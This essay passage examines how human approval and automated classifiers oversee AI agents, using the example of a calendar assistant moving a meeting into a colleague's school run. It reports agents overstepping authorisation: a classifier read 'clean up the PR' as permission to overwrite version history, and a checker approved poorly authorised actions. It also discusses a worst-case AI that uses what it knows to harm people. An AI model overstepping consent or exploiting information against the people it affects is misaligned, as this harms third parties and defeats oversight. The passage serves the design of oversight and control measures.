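A classifier can assess whether an action is dangerous, but it has no authority to accept a loss on Ana's behalf. Even if it correctly predicts that she would agree, she hasn't agreed. A finding that the move is harmless to the company also doesn't establish whether her colleagues' convenience justifies the harm to her.

Consent is already harder for the classifier to judge than danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the existing version history.

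Auto mode also looks for consent from the person giving the instructions. It gives other people some protection, since by default it blocks commands on a shared computing cluster that would affect other users' jobs. But the user can clear some blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. This is reasonable when the files are the user's own. In a shared assistant with the same design, Ben could write "Yes, move it into Ana's private hour". His approval would be specific, but Ana is the one who should give it. If the classifier kept blocking the move, the software would eventually ask Ben for approval.

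A low estimate of risk can also outweigh a lack of permission. The checker in Codex rates risk and authorisation separately. In one run by Yang and colleagues with the scope stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. The reasons it gave usually included that the action was small or reversible, which could also be said of moving a meeting.

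The operator should therefore let the classifier block an override or send it to a human, but never approve one. An ask rule in Claude Code already works this way, because it prompts a human even in auto mode. In Ana's case, the prompt would have to go to her or the lead.

Some users similarly choose to decide for themselves when an agent's action would reach someone else. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at companies that use auto mode. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses it for all his own coding, but switches back to manual approval before the agent sends reviews of other people's code. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for its own blog, so they aren't a representative sample.

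### A better request

When a request does reach the lead, it should show who gains, who loses and what else the team could do:

| | Meeting moves to Tuesday at three | Meeting stays | Meeting moves to Wednesday at eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Can't collect her son; running loss rises from 1 to 6 points | No change | Loses 1 point |
| Ben and three colleagues | Gain 3 points each | No change | Gain 2 points each |

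The third option would gain the team 4 × 2 − 1 = 7 points, as much as the Tuesday slot, with very little loss to Ana. A lead who sees only the first two options may therefore approve an unnecessary loss.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest several ways to make approvers think before approving. The lead could record a decision before seeing what the assistant recommends, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor the decision. The lead could also have to answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" For Ana's meeting, "Who will collect her son?" would be better, because the lead couldn't answer it with "business need". Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on the machine, so the operator should save these questions for serious losses.

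A second approver can help if the two decide independently. Suppose each stops 30% of the wrong actions, and an action needs both approvals. Together they stop 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If each also rejects 5% of the good actions, together they reject almost 10%. But if the second approver sees the first approval and simply agrees, the pair still stops only 30% of the wrong actions. The software should therefore hide the first answer until the second approver has answered. Even then, two people who read the same incomplete request will often make the same mistake.

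Rotating approvers and giving them breaks can reduce tiredness, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Rotation could also work against Ana, because a manager from another team may be more alert than the lead but has never heard of the school run. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. If the lead arranged one month's meetings by hand each year, they would at least have to ask who needs to leave at three.

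### Testing the approver

The September 2026 draft of *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a standard record of what an agent may do and what evidence supports it. The draft defines five autonomy tiers, T0 to T4. An agent that needs approval for every material action belongs in T2 only if people actually review those actions. If the logs show people approving by reflex, the agent is classified as T3 instead, the tier for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help only when they are unsure or detect a hazard.

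To tell the difference, the draft proposes checking how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they see its consequences. Mitchell and colleagues would also check whether review time rises with the complexity of the request, and whether approvers still ask for more information when the stakes are high. These signs are easy to collect but ambiguous, since a lead may approve faster because of either boredom or experience.

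Habituation testing measures the catch rate directly. The operator occasionally plants a request that the lead should reject, such as moving a colleague's urgent treatment to allow a longer lunch. The software blocks the change even if the lead approves it, and does not notify the colleague. If the lead approves too many planted requests, the operator can arrange a break, a rotation or more training.

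A small team will learn slowly from such tests. If the lead catches 8 of 10 planted requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If the lead catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71–87%, but Ana's team may not have a hundred genuine requests in a year. An operator that serves many teams could pool their results, although the pooled rate would hide a lead who approves everything.

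Planted requests may also improve review by making bad requests less rare. If 30 of 1,000 genuine requests are bad, adding 78 planted ones raises the share of bad requests from 3% to 10%. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, rejection is then justified when the evidence is at least 9 times as likely to appear with a bad request as with a good one, down from about 32 times. The lead will probably catch more of the genuine bad requests, but may also reject more good ones.

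Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. For example, a lead who knows that the operator tracks review time can leave a request open without reading it. Planted requests are harder to game, provided they don't all describe the same kind of situation.

### Limits on what approval can permit

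Even a lead who passes these tests will approve some bad overrides, so the operator should limit the damage that one approval can do. The operator should prohibit a few kinds of loss outright, so that nobody can approve them. Claude Code's deny rules apply even in the mode that switches off almost every other check, and an operator could protect urgent medical appointments in the same way. The list of prohibitions should be short, because a prohibition also blocks the rare override that everyone would consider right.

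For other losses, Ana should receive notice before the change takes effect, with the reason and the approver's name. Even if she can't stop the move, a day's notice gives her time to find someone to collect her son. She should also be able to appeal to someone other than the approver. Because so few people appealed in the Michigan and Cigna cases, the notice should let her object with one click.

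An appeal is most useful if the meeting stays as scheduled until someone decides the appeal. This gives Ana a temporary veto, so the operator should set a short deadline and allow only one appeal per change. In Carla's case, where delay itself does harm, someone may have to decide the appeal the same day or find a temporary arrangement.

An undo function protects users less than it appears to. If an agent changes a parent's calendar and the parent misses a three o'clock pickup, restoring the calendar afterward doesn't undo the missed pickup. An operator shouldn't treat an action as reversible merely because the software can reverse its own part in it.

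Compensation can solve some of the remaining problems. Suppose the four colleagues who gain 3 points each owe Ana favours worth 5 points in total. They still gain 7 points overall, and she breaks even. If they would gain only 1 point each, the favours would outweigh their total gain of 4 points, and Ben would have a good reason to drop his request. But this works only for losses that a favour can make up for. It also gives Ana a reason to exaggerate her loss, so the team would do better to agree on standard favours in advance.

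### When to rely on the agent

Approval is less necessary if the operator can safely leave some decisions to the agent. *Friend or Foe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026), analyses this choice for an action that helps some people and harms others, when nobody knows whether the AI system shares its designer's goals. Its main example is a medical treatment that scores plus 1 for each patient it helps and minus 1 for each patient it harms. Leaving a patient untreated scores zero.

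The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients. They can fix how many patients the AI treats and restrict the information the AI uses to choose them. The designer then compares the best case, in which the AI uses that information to help, with the worst case, in which the AI uses it to do harm.

Suppose 400 of 900 patients would benefit from treatment. If the AI has unlimited information and must treat 400 people, it scores +400 in the best case, by treating exactly the right ones, and −400 in the worst, by treating 400 of the other 500. Capping treatment at fewer people limits the possible harm, but it reduces the possible benefit by the same amount.

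Restricting the AI's information can improve this trade-off. Suppose the AI may treat only 150 people, and its information is coarse enough that at least a third of any set of patients it can single out would benefit. In the best case, it still finds 150 people who benefit, for a net score of +150. In the worst case, it helps 50 and harms 100, for a net score of −50. The possible net benefit is now three times the possible net harm.

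Fudenberg and Liang call the set of best available combinations the risk-reward frontier. On this frontier, the designer can improve the best case only by accepting a worse worst case, so the choice of point depends on how cautious the designer is. If the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best, unlimited information scores −100, treating nobody scores 0, and the restricted version scores +25.

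When a treatment is unlikely to help, the AI should get information that can identify people who would clearly benefit, but only limited information about who would clearly be harmed. When the treatment usually helps, the reverse applies.

The model also implies that a designer should rely on the AI mainly in groups where about half the people would benefit. In one example, the success rates in three age groups are 44%, 70% and 10%. As the designer becomes more cautious, they stop relying on the AI first for the 10% group, then the 70% group, and last the 44% group. Where almost everyone or almost no one benefits, a fixed rule already does well, so the AI's discretion adds little to justify the risk.

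An operator could apply this to overrides by setting rules that forbid the types that almost always turn out badly and allow the types that almost always turn out well, leaving only the mixed types to judgement. But the model adds up everyone's results, so a policy could score well even if Ana is among the people harmed every time. She also has the most reason to want a human to review the mixed cases.

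Limiting information about harm, for example by hiding the school run from the assistant, stops the assistant from exploiting that information but also from planning around it. The operator could keep Ana's private hours in the gate's software, which would hold any move that clashes with them without telling the assistant why. The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the AI is either entirely on the designer's side or entirely against it, so it doesn't cover an assistant that simply overlooks the school run.

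### Relaxing approval as the agent proves reliable

Many developers and governance bodies favour graduated autonomy, in which an operator relaxes approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. People can then concentrate on the decisions that still need them. This approach is attractive for long tasks, where nobody could carefully review every step.

Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is an objection to letting the assistant make ordinary decisions, because the lead would get even less practice for the difficult ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles* likewise notes that people who watch a competent system become slow and disengaged. The operator may therefore have to leave some ordinary decisions to the lead even when the assistant would make them well.

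A good overall record may also be weak evidence that overrides are reliable. Suppose the assistant makes 300 calendar changes without a known mistake. If mistakes are independent, the operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. But if only three of those changes were overrides, the operator can be 95% confident only that the error rate for overrides is below 63%. This evidence is weaker still if "no known mistake" means only that a tired lead approved the change and Ana didn't complain.

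The operator should therefore relax approval for one type of loss at a time, starting with small ones, and ask the people who bore the losses whether the decisions were right. It should also be ready to restore the approval requirement. The financial-services draft says that a new model, new tools or wider access can invalidate earlier evidence about an agent. For example, a year of sensible decisions about lunch hours wouldn't justify letting next year's model move a meeting into Ana's school run without approval.
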